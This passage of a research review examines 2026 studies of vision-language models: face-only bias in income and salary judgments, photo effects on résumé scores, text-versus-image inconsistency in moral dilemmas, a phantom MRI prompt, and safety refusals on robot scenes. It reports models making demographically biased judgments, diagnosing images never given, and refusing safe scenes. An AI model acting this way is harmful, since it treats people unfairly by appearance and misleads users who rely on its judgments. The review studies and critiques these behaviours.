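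Yu and colleagues cite earlier research showing that colour, size and position also guide people's attention. They did not test people on the same pages, so their study can't show whether agents are more easily swayed than people.

### Changing only the face

Comparing photos of different people doesn't isolate the effect of the face, because clothes, setting and expression vary too. In *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) started with 48 photographs of people in six occupations. They used an image editor to change only the face, producing ten versions of each photograph, with one man and one woman for each of five races. They tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Qwen3-VL-Plus, Llama-3.2-90B-Vision and DeepSeek-VL2.

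In one task, the models were shown two versions of the same photograph and had to choose who earned more, who was better educated or whom they would feel more comfortable approaching. On income, the four models with reported results picked the favoured group 88–93% of the time, averaged over all pairings of groups. With no real preference, the figure would be about 56%. The models often favoured White men and passed over Black women. On whom to approach, their preferences were weaker (68–79%) and tended to favour women.

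These numbers are weaker evidence of bias in decisions than they appear. The prompt asked the models to mimic society's stereotypes, so a high score partly shows that a model knows those stereotypes. Other wordings gave similar results, but a model can answer even a neutral question about who earns more by guessing from population averages. Average incomes differ by race and sex, which can justify a guess about a stranger's income but not a decision about what to pay someone.

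Results were less uniform in a task closer to a real decision, in which the models recommended a salary based on a job title, a short biography and a portrait. Every portrait appeared with every biography for its occupation, making 24,000 combinations. Changing the face still changed the salary, but how much and in which direction depended on the model and the occupation. Some models recommended much less for non-white chief executives, while in other jobs the racial gaps shrank or reversed. Gaps between men and women were usually smaller. A few very large recommendations could move an average considerably, and the researchers warn that these outliers and the reversals can weaken tests on the pooled data.

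When the models instead picked a salary bracket from the photo and occupation alone, they placed men higher than women. For education, GPT-5 and Llama placed women higher, and Qwen placed men higher. DeepSeek gave nearly the same answer for everyone, so it is another model that looks fair because it barely responds to the picture.

The study also shows why matched faces matter. The researchers compared Gemini's salary brackets for their own matched faces with its brackets for an earlier set of ordinary photographs, measuring how far each group's answers departed from the overall distribution. The departure was between 1.8 and 12 times as large with the ordinary photographs, depending on the group. Much of what looks like a response to race or sex in unmatched photos may be a response to clothes and surroundings. The education results were mixed, with the matched faces producing the larger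 departure for three of the five racial groups.

### Photos on résumés

Yu, Park and Moon (2026) tested how adding a photo to a résumé affects the scores VLMs give it in *PopResume*. They generated about 60,900 résumés for five occupations, using American population statistics so that education, experience, names and addresses varied together realistically. Four VLMs (Qwen2.5-VL-7B, InternVL2-8B, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite) scored images of the résumés from 0 to 100, with and without a synthetic profile photo.

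The researchers separated three ways an applicant's sex can affect the score. Part of the effect may come through qualifications, and American law can permit a difference in outcomes that an employer justifies by job-related criteria. Part may come through proxies such as names and addresses, and the researchers treat this part as impermissible. The rest is the direct effect, which is how much the average score would change if the applicant's sex changed but the qualifications, name and address stayed the same.

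Adding a photo made the direct effect noticeably larger in 8 of 20 comparisons that kept the model and occupation the same, so a photo risks bias but does not guarantee it.

The measure of the direct effect is probably flawed, however. Without a photo, a model can infer an applicant's sex or race only from details such as the name, so the true direct effect should be zero. Yet the study found a significant direct effect in 49 of 80 cases without photos, including résumés supplied as text. The researchers suggest that the models inferred sex or race from names and other details, but under their own definitions, an effect through the name is a proxy effect. Their method groups rare categories to stabilize the estimates, and if it grouped names this way, some of the names' influence could have been counted as part of the direct effect. The comparison between résumés with and without photos is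 more trustworthy, since any such error should affect both.

### Attractiveness

Since the 1970s, psychologists have found that people assume attractive people have unrelated virtues such as intelligence and honesty. This is called the attractiveness halo effect. In *Beauty and the Bias*, Gulati, D'Incà and colleagues (2025) tested for this effect in seven open models with 4 to 13 billion parameters. They used photographs of 462 people, each with and without a beauty filter. Human raters had rated 96.1% of the faces as more attractive with the filter.

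The models were shown one face at a time and chose between two descriptions, such as "confident" and "insecure". The 91 pairs of descriptions covered jobs, traits and conditions. The researchers rotated the order of the options and repeated each question with three random seeds. On average, the filter made a statistically significant difference for 86.2% of the pairs. Where one description was clearly more flattering, the models chose it more often for filtered faces in 94.8% of cases.

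Those percentages measure how often effects were significant, not how large they were. A beauty filter may also smooth the skin and make a person look younger, so apparent age could explain some of the effect. The models had to pick one of the two descriptions. They might have declined to guess if they had been allowed to, which would be the better answer.

### Treating groups alike and declining to judge

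*FairLens* (Khazaie, Radwan and Raza, September 2026) gave eight models that option. It used 1,505 photographs of real faces and 38 multiple-choice questions about hiring, law and healthcare, but not lending. Some questions supplied the evidence, for example by stating that a candidate met every requirement. Others were about something a face can't show, such as whether the person poses a security threat, so the right answer was "Cannot tell". The photographs were not matched pairs.

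| Model | Sound answers | Gap between groups in adverse answers (points) | Role or status assigned from the face |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ovis2.5 | 93.8% | 0.4 | 5.4% |
| InternVL3 | 88.1% | 0.3 | 7.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 85.7% | 2.0 | 13.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 77.1% | 0.2 | 6.9% |
| Qwen3-VL | 65.8% | 1.2 | 31.9% |
| CogVLM | 62.3% | 2.1 | 30.6% |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 35.0% | 4.0 | 82.2% |
| Llama-3.2-Vision | 21.9% | 6.2 | 99.0% |

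The last column covers questions about roles and status, such as whether someone is a nurse or a doctor. Llama-3.2-Vision picked an answer 99% of the time, and this rate differed by only 0.7 points between groups. The model would have passed a test of equal treatment alone on these questions, even though it assigned jobs to nearly everyone based on their faces.

A small gap in percentage points can also be a large ratio. In hiring, Qwen3-VL gave adverse answers about men 1.4% of the time and about women 0.3% of the time, a ratio of nearly five. But some of the ratios rest on very few answers. For InternVL3 in healthcare, adverse answers were nine times as common for Black faces as for Asian ones (0.9% against 0.1%). With 171 Asian faces and six relevant questions, 0.1% is a single answer, and one more would have halved the ratio. Khazaie and colleagues report no confidence intervals or significance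 tests, and without matched faces they can't rule out that differences in expression or lighting caused the gaps.

Medicine needs a different standard, because age, sex and ancestry can be evidence about disease. Vohra (2026), in *Hearsay*, asked Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro about medical images without attaching any. The models often gave a diagnosis anyway, and it varied with the description of the patient. Claude diagnosed melanoma in nearly every response about a mole on a 65-year-old white man. Melanoma is more common in older white people, so it would be sensible for a model to consider that alongside a photograph, but it should not diagnose a mole it has never seen. A study of how patients' appearance affects diagnoses should therefore include runs with no image, to measure how much of the answer depends on the picture.

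### Is it a fault if people do the same?

People in the experiments by Cherep and colleagues preferred optimised pictures about as strongly as several of the models did. One could conclude that the models are choosing correctly, because an assistant chooses on someone's behalf and should pick the chair on the terrace if that person would have. The terrace may help buyers imagine the chair in use, and a seller who photographs chairs carefully may also be careful about their quality. An assistant that ignored presentation entirely might keep recommending things its users dislike.

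But people often delegate a choice because they want a better result than their own quick glance would give. A shopper who learned that the model chose a chair because it was pictured on a terrace, and that the other chair was sturdier, would probably feel let down, even if most people would have made the same mistake. The mistake is also easier to exploit when many shoppers use the same model. A seller can't test pictures on a particular shopper beforehand, but can test a thousand on a model that a million shoppers use and keep those that work on it, whether or not people like them.

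Both arguments have merit because they apply different standards. If a retailer wants to predict which catalogue photo customers will like, a model should match human choices, and it succeeds when the terrace sways it. The right test is to show people and models the same pairs of photos. On the evidence so far, models would distinguish plain photos from polished ones reasonably well but rank the polished ones badly.

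If the model is shopping for someone, the important question is whether that person gets the better item. None of these studies can answer it, because none established which chair or hotel was better for the user. A tester could do so by stating what the user wants, making one option better on those points, and finding how large an advantage the terrace photograph can overcome. A developer could then express that advantage as a discount, as in the $30 example, to see how much the influence costs. If the two chairs are equally good, the influence doesn't hurt the shopper, but the seller with the plain photograph still loses a sale.

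When a model judges people, its choices affect someone other than the user. An employer who favours attractive applicants might be quite satisfied with a model that does the same and matches human choices perfectly, but less attractive applicants would still have a legitimate complaint. They are worse off if humans share the model's bias, because they then face it wherever they apply. The influence is also harmful when two candidates are equally good. A utility gap of just 0.2 in favour of one group would decide such ties 55% to 45%, so over 1,000 ties that group would get 100 more jobs than the other.

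## The same situation shown as a picture or told in words

A delivery robot could learn that a path is blocked from its camera or from a text message. If both sources contain the same facts, the robot should make the same decision. The modality gap is the difference in a model's decisions when it gets the same facts as text and as a picture:

modality gap = P(action | facts as text) − P(action | facts as a picture).

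A modality gap is different from the effect of what a picture shows. *MM-SCALE* (2026), a benchmark of moral judgments about images, is based on the observation that a picture can soften, worsen or change the meaning of the same written action. For example, breaking a car window looks like vandalism if the picture shows an empty car, but like a rescue if it shows a dog trapped in the heat. A model that judges these two cases differently is responding to the facts. It has a modality gap only if its judgment changes when the picture of the trapped dog is replaced with a sentence stating that a dog is trapped.

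A picture and a description of the same situation are never exactly equivalent, because a picture of a dog shows its size, breed and colour, while the word "dog" does not. Researchers get close to equivalence by replacing single words with pictures, or by printing the whole text as an image.

### Recognising, reading and reasoning

In *TokenSwap*, Hua, Bishop and colleagues (2026) replaced an average of 4.6 words or phrases with pictures in each of 1,516 multiple-choice exam questions. All 42 models they tested became less accurate. The drop averaged 19.6 percentage points and ranged from 4.2 for Gemini 3 Flash to 47.4 for InternVL2-8B. Models trained to reason before answering lost 10.1 points on average, compared with 25.5 for the others, but telling the others to think step by step didn't reliably help.

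In one control, the researchers kept the words and added blank white images. Accuracy stayed within one point of the text-only result, so the longer input didn't cause the loss. In another, they used pictures of the printed words instead of the objects, and the gap between picture and text accuracy was much smaller. Most of the loss therefore came from recognising what the pictures showed. Unclear pictures may explain some of this loss, since two people choosing among four options identified only 92% and 89% of the intended concepts. Even at 92%, nearly a third of the questions would contain at least one picture that a person would misread.

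Images of printed text avoid most of this ambiguity, but models can still do worse on them than on the text itself. Sun, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Reading, Not Thinking*, gave seven models the same questions as text and as images of text. On school maths problems, Qwen3-VL-8B got 94% right from text and 31% from images. When it transcribed the image first and answered from the transcript, it got 95%. It could evidently read and solve the problems, but often failed to do both when answering directly from the image. Most of the models skipped the working when the question came as an image, and their responses were 8.6 to 85 times shorter.

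The gap also depends on the model and the material. GPT-5.2 solved about 96% of the maths problems in either form, but transcribing first lowered its score to 68%. On questions about scientific articles, it got 52% right from text and 77% from images of the pages. Changing the font could alter accuracy by up to 38 points, a far bigger effect than van Sprang and colleagues found with their three fonts. Handwriting lowered it the most. A single figure for a model's modality gap is therefore hard to interpret without a description of the images.

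### Moral dilemmas in three forms

Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Distraction Undermines Moral Reasoning in Vision-Language Models*, looked for a modality gap in moral decisions. Their Moral Dilemma Simulation is a program that draws dilemmas as scenes from a simple video game. It produced 84,240 samples from 23 dilemmas, including the trolley problem, in which diverting a runaway trolley saves some people and kills others. Each image contains the scene and a written description that ends in a yes-or-no question. Six models answered in three conditions:

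- **Text:** the model gets only the written description.
- **Caption:** the model describes the image and transcribes its text, then answers from what it has written, without the image.
- **Image:** the model gets only the image.

Two subtractions split the total difference:

text − image = (text − caption) + (caption − image).

Yang and colleagues call the first part the context gap and attribute it to the extra detail in the scene. They call the second part the modality gap, using the term more narrowly than above, and attribute it to visual processing. One of their measures is how much a model's log-odds of acting change when the action uses someone's death as a means of saving others rather than causing it as a side effect. For Llama 3.2 90B, the change was −0.42 with text, −0.24 with captions and +0.06 with images, so the context gap is 0.18 and the modality gap 0.30. Using someone as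 a means cut the odds of acting by about a third with text but barely changed them with images.

The contrast is starkest in 2,105 samples that varied only the number of people. With text, Llama acted in about 10% of scenes when acting would sacrifice ten lives for each one saved, and in about 60% when acting would save ten for each one sacrificed. With images, it acted in 30–35% of scenes whatever the ratio.

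LLaVA-v1.6-34B chose to act in about 10% of scenes with text and nearly 100% with images. Its answers hardly depended on the numbers in any condition, so images could not have made it much less sensitive to them. The images changed its usual answer from no to yes, which could reflect a more permissive judgment or only a tendency to say yes to questions about images. Rewording half the questions so that "yes" means not acting would distinguish these explanations.

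Gemini 2.5 Flash kept responding to the numbers in all three conditions, and Qwen3-VL-32B was more consistent than the smaller Qwen3-VL-8B. The sixth model was GPT-4o-mini. The study included no models released in 2026.

A modality gap shows that a model is inconsistent, but not which of its answers is better. Llama's text answers look better because they reflected how many people would die. It is less clear which answers are better in another of the study's findings. With text, the models preferred to save humans over animals and the young over the old, but also women over men and the poor over the rich. With images, nearly all these preferences shrank towards zero. Yang and colleagues treat this as a collapse of social values. The weaker preference for humans over animals is alarming, but a model has arguably improved if it stops choosing whom to save by sex or wealth.

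They also report that images amplified demographic bias, which seems to contradict the shrinking preferences. In trolley problems that varied the number of characters and their attributes together, the attributes accounted for 58% of the explained influence on Qwen3-VL-8B's decisions with captions and 95% with images. These shares can't show whether the bias grew, because the total influence can shrink. If the influence of the attributes fell from 58 units to 38 and the influence of everything else fell from 42 to 2, the attributes' share would still rise to 95%.

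### Do pictures trigger intuition?

Yang and colleagues explain their results with dual-process theory, which divides human thinking into a fast, intuitive system and a slow, deliberate one. They argue that images activate "intuition-like pathways" that override the safer reasoning seen with text. The best evidence for this is that Llama's choices did not depend on the number of deaths, since weighing lives takes deliberation.

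In the version of the theory that Yang and colleagues cite, intuition produces an immediate aversion to harming someone, and deliberation is needed to override it for the greater good. If images made models rely on intuition, the models should have become less willing to sacrifice people. Instead, several became more willing to use a person as a means, and LLaVA agreed to nearly every sacrifice.

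The caption condition is also a poor comparison for testing the theory. Every condition required a bare yes or no, but in the caption condition the model first wrote an account of the dilemma, its consequences and "related moral conflict". That is close to the step-by-step reasoning that shrank the effect of Ong's pictures. The extra writing may therefore cause the difference between captions and images, which the subtraction attributes to vision. Conversely, if the model misdescribes the scene, its mistake counts towards the context gap, although the cause is visual. Researchers could check the effect of the writing by letting the model write its caption and then answer with the image still in view. If its answers matched those in the caption condition, the writing would be the likelier explanation.

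The models wrote no analysis in either condition, so extra writing can't explain the difference between text and images. But the conditions differ in more than modality, because the image adds a cartoonish scene. This may lead a model to treat the dilemma as a game, where sacrificing a character harms no one. Using an image of the written description on a plain background would remove the scene, and adding "this is a scene from a video game" to the text version would test the effect of presenting the dilemma as a game.

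Yang and colleagues tested whether the models could read the images, and report that all of them transcribed the text with more than 95% similarity to the original. But their appendix gives an average of 91.8% for GPT-4o-mini. On the trolley problems that varied both numbers and people, GPT-4o-mini scored 67.3% and Llama 84.4%, though these figures count refusals to transcribe as failures. Scores were at least 95% on the samples that varied only the numbers, so Llama's flat response there probably isn't a reading failure. However, an error can change the dilemma and barely lower the similarity score. A 200-character description that turned "10" into "1" would still score over 99%. A model could also copy a sentence correctly without connecting it to the figures in the scene. A better check would be to ask the model how many people will die if it acts and how many if it doesn't.

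Gemini rarely refused to answer, even without images. It refused about 1% of the single-feature dilemmas with text and 0.5% with images, and on the trolley problems the rate fell from 0.55% to 0.06%. The paper nevertheless describes a "high refusal rate" with text and captions that fell to near zero with images, and also cites this as evidence that images bypass safety training.

Sun and colleagues found that models write out less reasoning when a question arrives as an image. "Fast thinking" is a fair description if it means only this, but the finding doesn't show that the models have a separate intuitive system, and the remedy didn't depend on one. Sun and colleagues fine-tuned two open models on the models' own text-based reasoning paired with images of the questions, which raised accuracy on images to at least the level of text.

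### One passage, two levels of trust

A model can read a passage in an image perfectly and still weigh it differently from the same passage given as text. Lee, Yoon and Kim (2026), in *Same Semantics, Different Outcome*, tested this with passages that contradicted the answers a model already gave. They first asked each of 13 models a factual question five times without a passage, and kept the question only if all five answers agreed. They then supplied a passage supporting a different answer, either as text or as a plain image of the same text. They counted a model as following the passage only if it gave the passage's answer in all three runs.

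They report the gap in a normalised form,

G = 100 × (I − T) / (I + T),

where *I* is the rate of following the passage as an image and *T* the rate of following it as text. Because they also report I − T, one can recover the two rates. The table does this for four models and both datasets. ConflictQA uses newly written passages, while NQ-Swap replaces the answer in an existing passage with another name or term.

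| Model | ConflictQA, text | ConflictQA, image | NQ-Swap, text | NQ-Swap, image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 21% | 53% | 34% | 55% |
| GPT-5.4 | 30% | 41% | 32% | 34% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 82% | 86% | 63% | 71% |
| LLaVA-v1.6-7B | 93% | 77% | 57% | 28% |

On ConflictQA, Claude was two and a half times as likely to change its original answer in response to an image as in response to the same words in text. LLaVA was influenced more by text. On each dataset, nine of the 13 models were influenced more by images, which Lee and colleagues describe as a weak but pervasive preference. "Weak" is accurate for most of the models, since the difference between images and text on ConflictQA was less than five points for seven of them.

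Reading errors can't explain LLaVA's result. When asked to transcribe the images, LLaVA and two other open models scored between 98% and 100% on a measure of overlap with the original text. The researchers didn't report this check for Claude, which had the strongest preference for images, but misreading a passage would be more likely to make a model ignore it than follow it.

How software prepares an image may matter as much as what the model has learned about trust. Qwen2.5-VL's G on NQ-Swap fell from +9.7 to −37.2, close to LLaVA's −34.9, when the researchers cut its images into tiles the way LLaVA's software does. The opposite change barely affected LLaVA. The tiles may also have made the text harder to read, so this doesn't prove that preprocessing changes trust directly.

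The preference became less stable when a model received one passage as text and another as an image, and the two contradicted both each other and the model's belief. Most open models tended to follow whichever passage came last. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's G on ConflictQA was −69 with the text last and +74 with the image last. Asking GPT-5.4 to consider both sources together made it favour the image more in both orders. If a test always puts the image in the same position, an effect of order could therefore look like a preference between pictures and text.

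### When words override the picture

Many studies report the opposite failure, in which a model follows the words and neglects the picture. *When Words Speak Louder Than Images* (Fang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a photograph of women playing soccer on a beach while men play volleyball. A model asked to fill the gap in "Some women are playing __ on the beach" may write "volleyball" because that word is more likely in such a sentence.

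Fang and colleagues tested five open models with 4 to 12 billion parameters. They also asked the models direct questions about each picture, such as whether the women were playing soccer. Sometimes a model answered all of these questions correctly but still completed the sentence wrongly. Changing "holding up to her" to "holding in front of her" could change the word the model filled in, although both phrases fit the picture.

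This failure is real but uncommon. Models that answered all the direct questions about an item correctly also completed the sentence correctly 90–98% of the time. Accuracy was 2 to 8 points lower where the wording most strongly favoured a wrong answer, though some of those comparisons had only 43 to 69 items on one side. The researchers add that the bias is harder to observe in stronger models.

Words can also interfere when they suggest no answer. Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Moground*, collected questions that a model could answer from a picture but not from its caption, such as the colour of a flag that the caption never mentions. When the caption was added, seven open models got wrong between 3.4% and 13.6% of the questions they had answered correctly from the picture alone. Other text of the same length, such as another picture's caption or the same words shuffled, always caused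 fewer of these errors, so the caption's content mattered. These rates overstate any drop in accuracy, because captions also corrected some wrong answers.

Whether words or pictures distract more varies from model to model. On a harder set, where picture questions came with irrelevant captions and reading questions came with irrelevant images, the models were generally more easily distracted when answering from the kind of input they handled less well. LLaVA-1.5-7B scored 85% on the picture questions and 66% on the reading questions. Captions changed 5.3% of its correct picture answers, and images changed 8.8% of its correct reading answers. The correlation between relative skill and relative distraction was 0.86, though across only seven models.

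Unrelated text can push answers in a consistent direction too. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *When Irrelevant Text Matters*, asked four open models yes-or-no questions about pictures, with and without a random passage from Wikipedia. The passage usually made "no" more likely. They describe the change through the margin *m*, the log-probability of "yes" minus that of "no":

m(with passage) ≈ a × m(without) + b.

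For LLaVA-1.5-7B on questions about whether an object was present, *a* was 0.55 and *b* was −1.05. The passage roughly halved the model's confidence and moved it towards "no". A margin of 1.5 (an 82% chance of "yes" if the only options are "yes" and "no") would fall to about −0.2 (44%). Only "yes" answers with a margin below 1.05/0.55, or about 1.9, would flip. Few answers had a margin that small, and 2.3% of all answers changed.

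The sentence introducing the passage could affect the answers far more than the passage itself. On a benchmark of mixed visual questions, Qwen2-VL-7B changed 4.3% of its answers when the passage followed the question without an introduction, and 42% when a line described the passage as a caption "possibly related to the image". Wang and colleagues conclude that models are more affected by text presented as relevant. But the supposed caption came last, so the model may have been answering whether the caption matched the picture, in which case "no" would have been correct. The Phi-3.5 results with contrary emojis raised a similar doubt about which item a model was judging.

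### A brain scan that wasn't there

A medical study gives the clearest reason to control the words that accompany an image. In *Prompts Without Evidence*, Vu and Balloccu (2026) gave 12 open models the written records of 701 people with major depression and 1,071 without it, and asked for a diagnosis. In one version of the prompt, they told the model it was also receiving MRI data but supplied none. In others, they added a real brain image, with or without measurements of brain regions, or replaced the scan with a photograph of a dog or a stylised drawing of a brain.

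They scored the diagnoses with F1, which here combines the share of depressed people the model finds with the share of its depression diagnoses that are correct. Merely mentioning the MRI raised Qwen2.5-VL-3B's F1 from 0.153 to 0.728. Falsely claiming that a different kind of scan, functional MRI, was available raised it to 0.702, while adding a sentence about the weather lowered it to 0.056.

Adding the phrase raised overall accuracy from 64% to 82%, although it contained no information about who was depressed. Without it, the model found about 58 of the 701 depressed people and raised no false alarms. With it, the model found about 437 and raised about 62 false alarms among the 1,071 others. Its estimated probability of depression went up in both groups. The phrase seems to have made the model more likely to diagnose depression in general, which helped because it had been diagnosing far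 too few people.

In an ordinary clinic, a scan might be weak evidence of illness, since doctors tend to order one when they suspect something. Here the prompt mentioned MRI data for everyone, so the mention was no evidence of illness. The effect may not be specific to scans, because in a trial with only 15 patients, "Data is provided below" also raised the estimated probability of depression.

Larger models' scores changed much less. Qwen2.5-VL-72B, for example, rose from 0.828 to 0.844. The mention made a few models worse, including Qwen3-VL-2B, which fell from 0.546 to 0.280. Results were also mixed on a second set of records, where the task was to detect cognitive decline. The study tested no closed models.

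Mentioning the scan without supplying it raised Qwen2.5-VL-3B's F1 by 0.575, and adding the scan and brain measurements then lowered it by 0.005. A tester who compared only the plain record with the full version would have seen a rise of 0.570 and probably credited the scan. For Ministral-3-3B, adding the scan and measurements raised F1 further, from 0.480 to 0.677, but F1 was still 0.675 when an unrelated picture replaced the scan. A test therefore needs one run with the words that introduce the image but without the image, and another with an unrelated image in its place. The first measures the effect of the words, and the second shows whether the model is using what the image depicts or just responding to the presence of an image.

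## Hazard judgments: seeing the danger and being willing to report it

When a prompt mentioned a brain scan that wasn't there, Qwen2.5-VL-3B correctly diagnosed many more people with depression, but it also began to diagnose it in people who didn't have it. Any rise in alarms or refusals is similarly ambiguous. If a change to an image makes a model report more hazards, the model may have become better at telling dangerous scenes from safe ones, or just more likely to report a hazard in any scene. A model that calls every scene dangerous never misses a hazard, so a test also needs safe scenes to measure how often the model raises false alarms.

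### Discrimination and criterion

Signal detection theory separates how well a judge distinguishes hazardous cases from safe ones from how readily it reports a hazard. It assumes that the judge weighs the evidence of danger in each case and raises an alarm when the evidence exceeds a threshold. Over many cases, the evidence forms two bell curves of equal width, one for hazardous cases and one for safe ones, which usually overlap. Discrimination, or d', is the distance between the centres of the two curves in standard deviations. The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between those centres, positive if the threshold is above the midpoint and negative if it is below. The higher c is, the more evidence the judge needs before raising an alarm.

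Both measures come from two rates. The hit rate, *H*, is the share of hazardous cases that the judge flags, and the false-alarm rate, *F*, is the share of safe cases that it flags:

d' = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z turns a share into a position on a standard bell curve, so z(0.5) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. A judge that flags 84% of hazards and 16% of safe cases has a d' of about 2 and a c of 0. A more reluctant judge with nearly the same d' might flag 50% of hazards and 2% of safe cases, which gives a c of about 1. *How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?* (2026), a benchmark that asks VLMs whether two photographs show the same animal, classes a d' of 1 as moderate and a d' of 2 as strong.

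### Rating buildings after earthquakes

*FearCaut-Qwen* (Zhou, 2026) applied these measures to post-earthquake photographs of 65 buildings. Qwen2.5-VL-7B rated each building green, yellow or red, where red means unsafe. It flagged 10 of the 37 unsafe buildings and raised no false alarms about the 28 buildings that were not unsafe.

A false-alarm rate of zero breaks the formulas, because z(0) is minus infinity. The usual remedy, the log-linear correction, adds 0.5 to each count and 1 to each total:

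H = 10.5 / 38 = 0.276, so z(H) = −0.594

F = 0.5 / 29 = 0.017, so z(F) = −2.114

d' = −0.594 + 2.114 = 1.52

c = −½ × (−0.594 − 2.114) = 1.35

The model distinguished unsafe buildings from the others fairly well, but it labeled a building unsafe only when the evidence was very strong, so it missed 27 unsafe buildings.

Zhou then changed the model's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers. To find what to add, Zhou recorded the activations while the model processed frightening and neutral photographs, and took the average difference between the two sets, called the fear direction. Adding half of this difference to the activations while the model assessed the buildings raised the share of unsafe buildings it flagged to 75.7%, or 28 of 37. The model gave 38 red ratings in total, so the other 10 were false alarms. With these counts, the formulas give a d' of 1.03 and a c of −0.16,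 which match the values in the paper.

| Condition | Unsafe buildings flagged (of 37) | False alarms (of 28) | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 10 | 0 | 1.52 | 1.35 |
| Correct description of the building supplied | 23 | 0 | 2.42 | 0.91 |
| Fear direction added | 28 | 10 | 1.03 | −0.16 |
| Fear direction subtracted | 0 | 0 | −0.11 | 2.17 |
| Random direction of the same size added | 12 | 2 | 0.92 | 0.90 |

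The second and third rows show the two kinds of improvement. Normally the model wrote its own description of the photographs and rated the building from that. When Zhou supplied the dataset's description instead, the model found 13 more unsafe buildings with no false alarms, mainly because its discrimination improved. With the fear direction, it found even more, but only because its criterion loosened. This difference would not be visible in overall accuracy. The fear direction raised accuracy in judging whether a building was red from 58% to 71%, because most buildings in the test were unsafe and a model more willing to call buildings unsafe was right more often.

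The fall in discrimination from 1.52 to 1.03 is much less certain than the change in criterion. If the original model had raised just one false alarm, its d' would also have been 1.03, but its c would still have been far higher (1.11, against −0.16 with the fear direction). Zhou also lowered the threshold on the original model's probabilities until it gave 38 red ratings. Changing the threshold doesn't change the evidence, so d' should have stayed at 1.52, but it fell to 0.53. Either the two bell curves fit this model poorly or 65 buildings are too few to measure d' well.

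This experiment changed the model's activations while the photographs of the buildings stayed the same. No frightening picture appeared beside them, so the results don't show that such a picture would make a model more cautious. They also don't show that the model felt fear, because the direction's name only describes how Zhou found it. With a direction found in the same way from happy photographs, the number of unsafe buildings the model flagged changed by only one. To test whether images have an influence, a researcher could place a frightening, happy or neutral picture beside each building's photograph and compare the ratings.

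The criterion summarises a pattern of answers and doesn't show where in the model the pattern arises. In Zhou's results, adding the fear direction only while the model described the photographs produced 94% of the increase in unsafe buildings flagged, compared with 6% when it was added only while the model chose a rating. These results don't fit the idea that the criterion is a final step, in which the model has seen the damage and decides whether to report it.

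### Drawing circles on a scene

Hinojosa and colleagues published SAVeS in March 2026 to test whether simple marks on an image can change a model's safety judgments. It has 60 instructions for a robot, each with an AI-generated safe scene and an unsafe one, such as the candies and the detergent pods described earlier. The researchers also used 67 pairs from MSSBench, a benchmark introduced in *Multimodal Situational Safety* (2024). The main comparison, on open models, had four conditions. One left the image unchanged and used coordinates in the prompt to tell the model which region to focus on. The researchers also tested closed models in the other three:

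- **Prompt only:** the prompt told the model to check for a safety risk before giving a plan.
- **Circles:** the prompt stayed the same, but coloured circles highlighted objects in the scene.
- **Circles and wording:** the prompt also told the model to look for the circles and focus on them.

GPT-5 sorted the answers into categories, and the researchers used these to calculate three main scores. Behavioural refusal accuracy is the share of unsafe scenes in which the model refused or named any risk. Grounded safety accuracy is the share of unsafe scenes in which it named the real hazard. The false refusal rate is the share of safe scenes in which it refused or named a risk.

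On the first score, a model gets full credit for refusing even if it invents the hazard. In the scene with the detergent pods, LLaVA-13B named the wrong danger, but its refusal still counted as correct behaviour. A high score therefore does not show that a model refused for a good reason.

The table shows four closed models' results on the MSSBench pairs. d' and c are calculated from the published percentages, with the log-linear correction.

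| Model and condition | Refused, unsafe scenes | Named the real hazard | Refused, safe scenes | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, prompt only | 55.2% | 44.8% | 10.4% | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| GPT-5, circles | 71.6% | 65.7% | 13.4% | 1.6 | 0.3 |
| GPT-5, circles and wording | 74.6% | 70.1% | 17.9% | 1.6 | 0.1 |
| GPT-5-mini, prompt only | 49.3% | 26.9% | 23.9% | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5-mini, circles | 58.2% | 41.8% | 13.4% | 1.3 | 0.4 |
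| GPT-5-mini, circles and wording | 80.6% | 53.7% | 32.8% | 1.3 | −0.2 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet, prompt only | 26.9% | 9.0% | 20.9% | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet, circles | 26.9% | 20.9% | 13.4% | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet, circles and wording | 61.2% | 10.4% | 49.3% | 0.3 | −0.1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, prompt only | 58.2% | 47.8% | 14.9% | 1.2 | 0.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, circles | 76.1% | 71.6% | 9.0% | 2.0 | 0.3 |
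| Gemini 3 Flash, circles and wording | 83.6% | 76.1% | 13.4% | 2.0 | 0.1 |

All four models refused the most unsafe scenes when given both circles and the extra wording. In every model, adding circles raised d' with little effect on c, and then adding the wording lowered c with little effect on d'. The difference was clearest in Claude. With circles, it refused no more of the unsafe scenes, but it named the real hazard more than twice as often and refused fewer safe scenes. With the extra wording, it refused far more often in both safe and unsafe scenes, and it usually failed to name the real hazard.

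With only 67 scenes of each kind, each d' has a margin of error of about 0.5, so the agreement among the four models is better evidence than any single row. The gain from the circles doesn't mean the models would spot more hazards unaided, since someone has to know which objects matter before drawing the circles.

The strongest condition changed both the words and the image, so its effect doesn't measure the influence of the image alone. Two further comparisons with Qwen3-VL-8B changed one thing at a time. In the first, the circles in the images were always red, and telling the model to focus on "red circles" instead of circles in general raised refusals from 46% to 73% in unsafe scenes and from 18% to 39% in safe ones. In the second, the prompt always asked for red circles, and making the circles white lowered refusals from 73% to 27% in unsafe scenes and from 39% to 10% in safe ones. This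 second comparison does measure image influence, which is large. Both changes mainly affected the criterion, which fell from 0.5 to −0.2 with the new wording and rose from −0.2 to 0.9 with the white circles.

Hinojosa and colleagues attribute the effect of colour to the association between red and danger. But the prompt instructed the model to check for a red circle and focus on it if there was one. The effect could instead come from this instruction, which gave the model no reason to focus on white circles.

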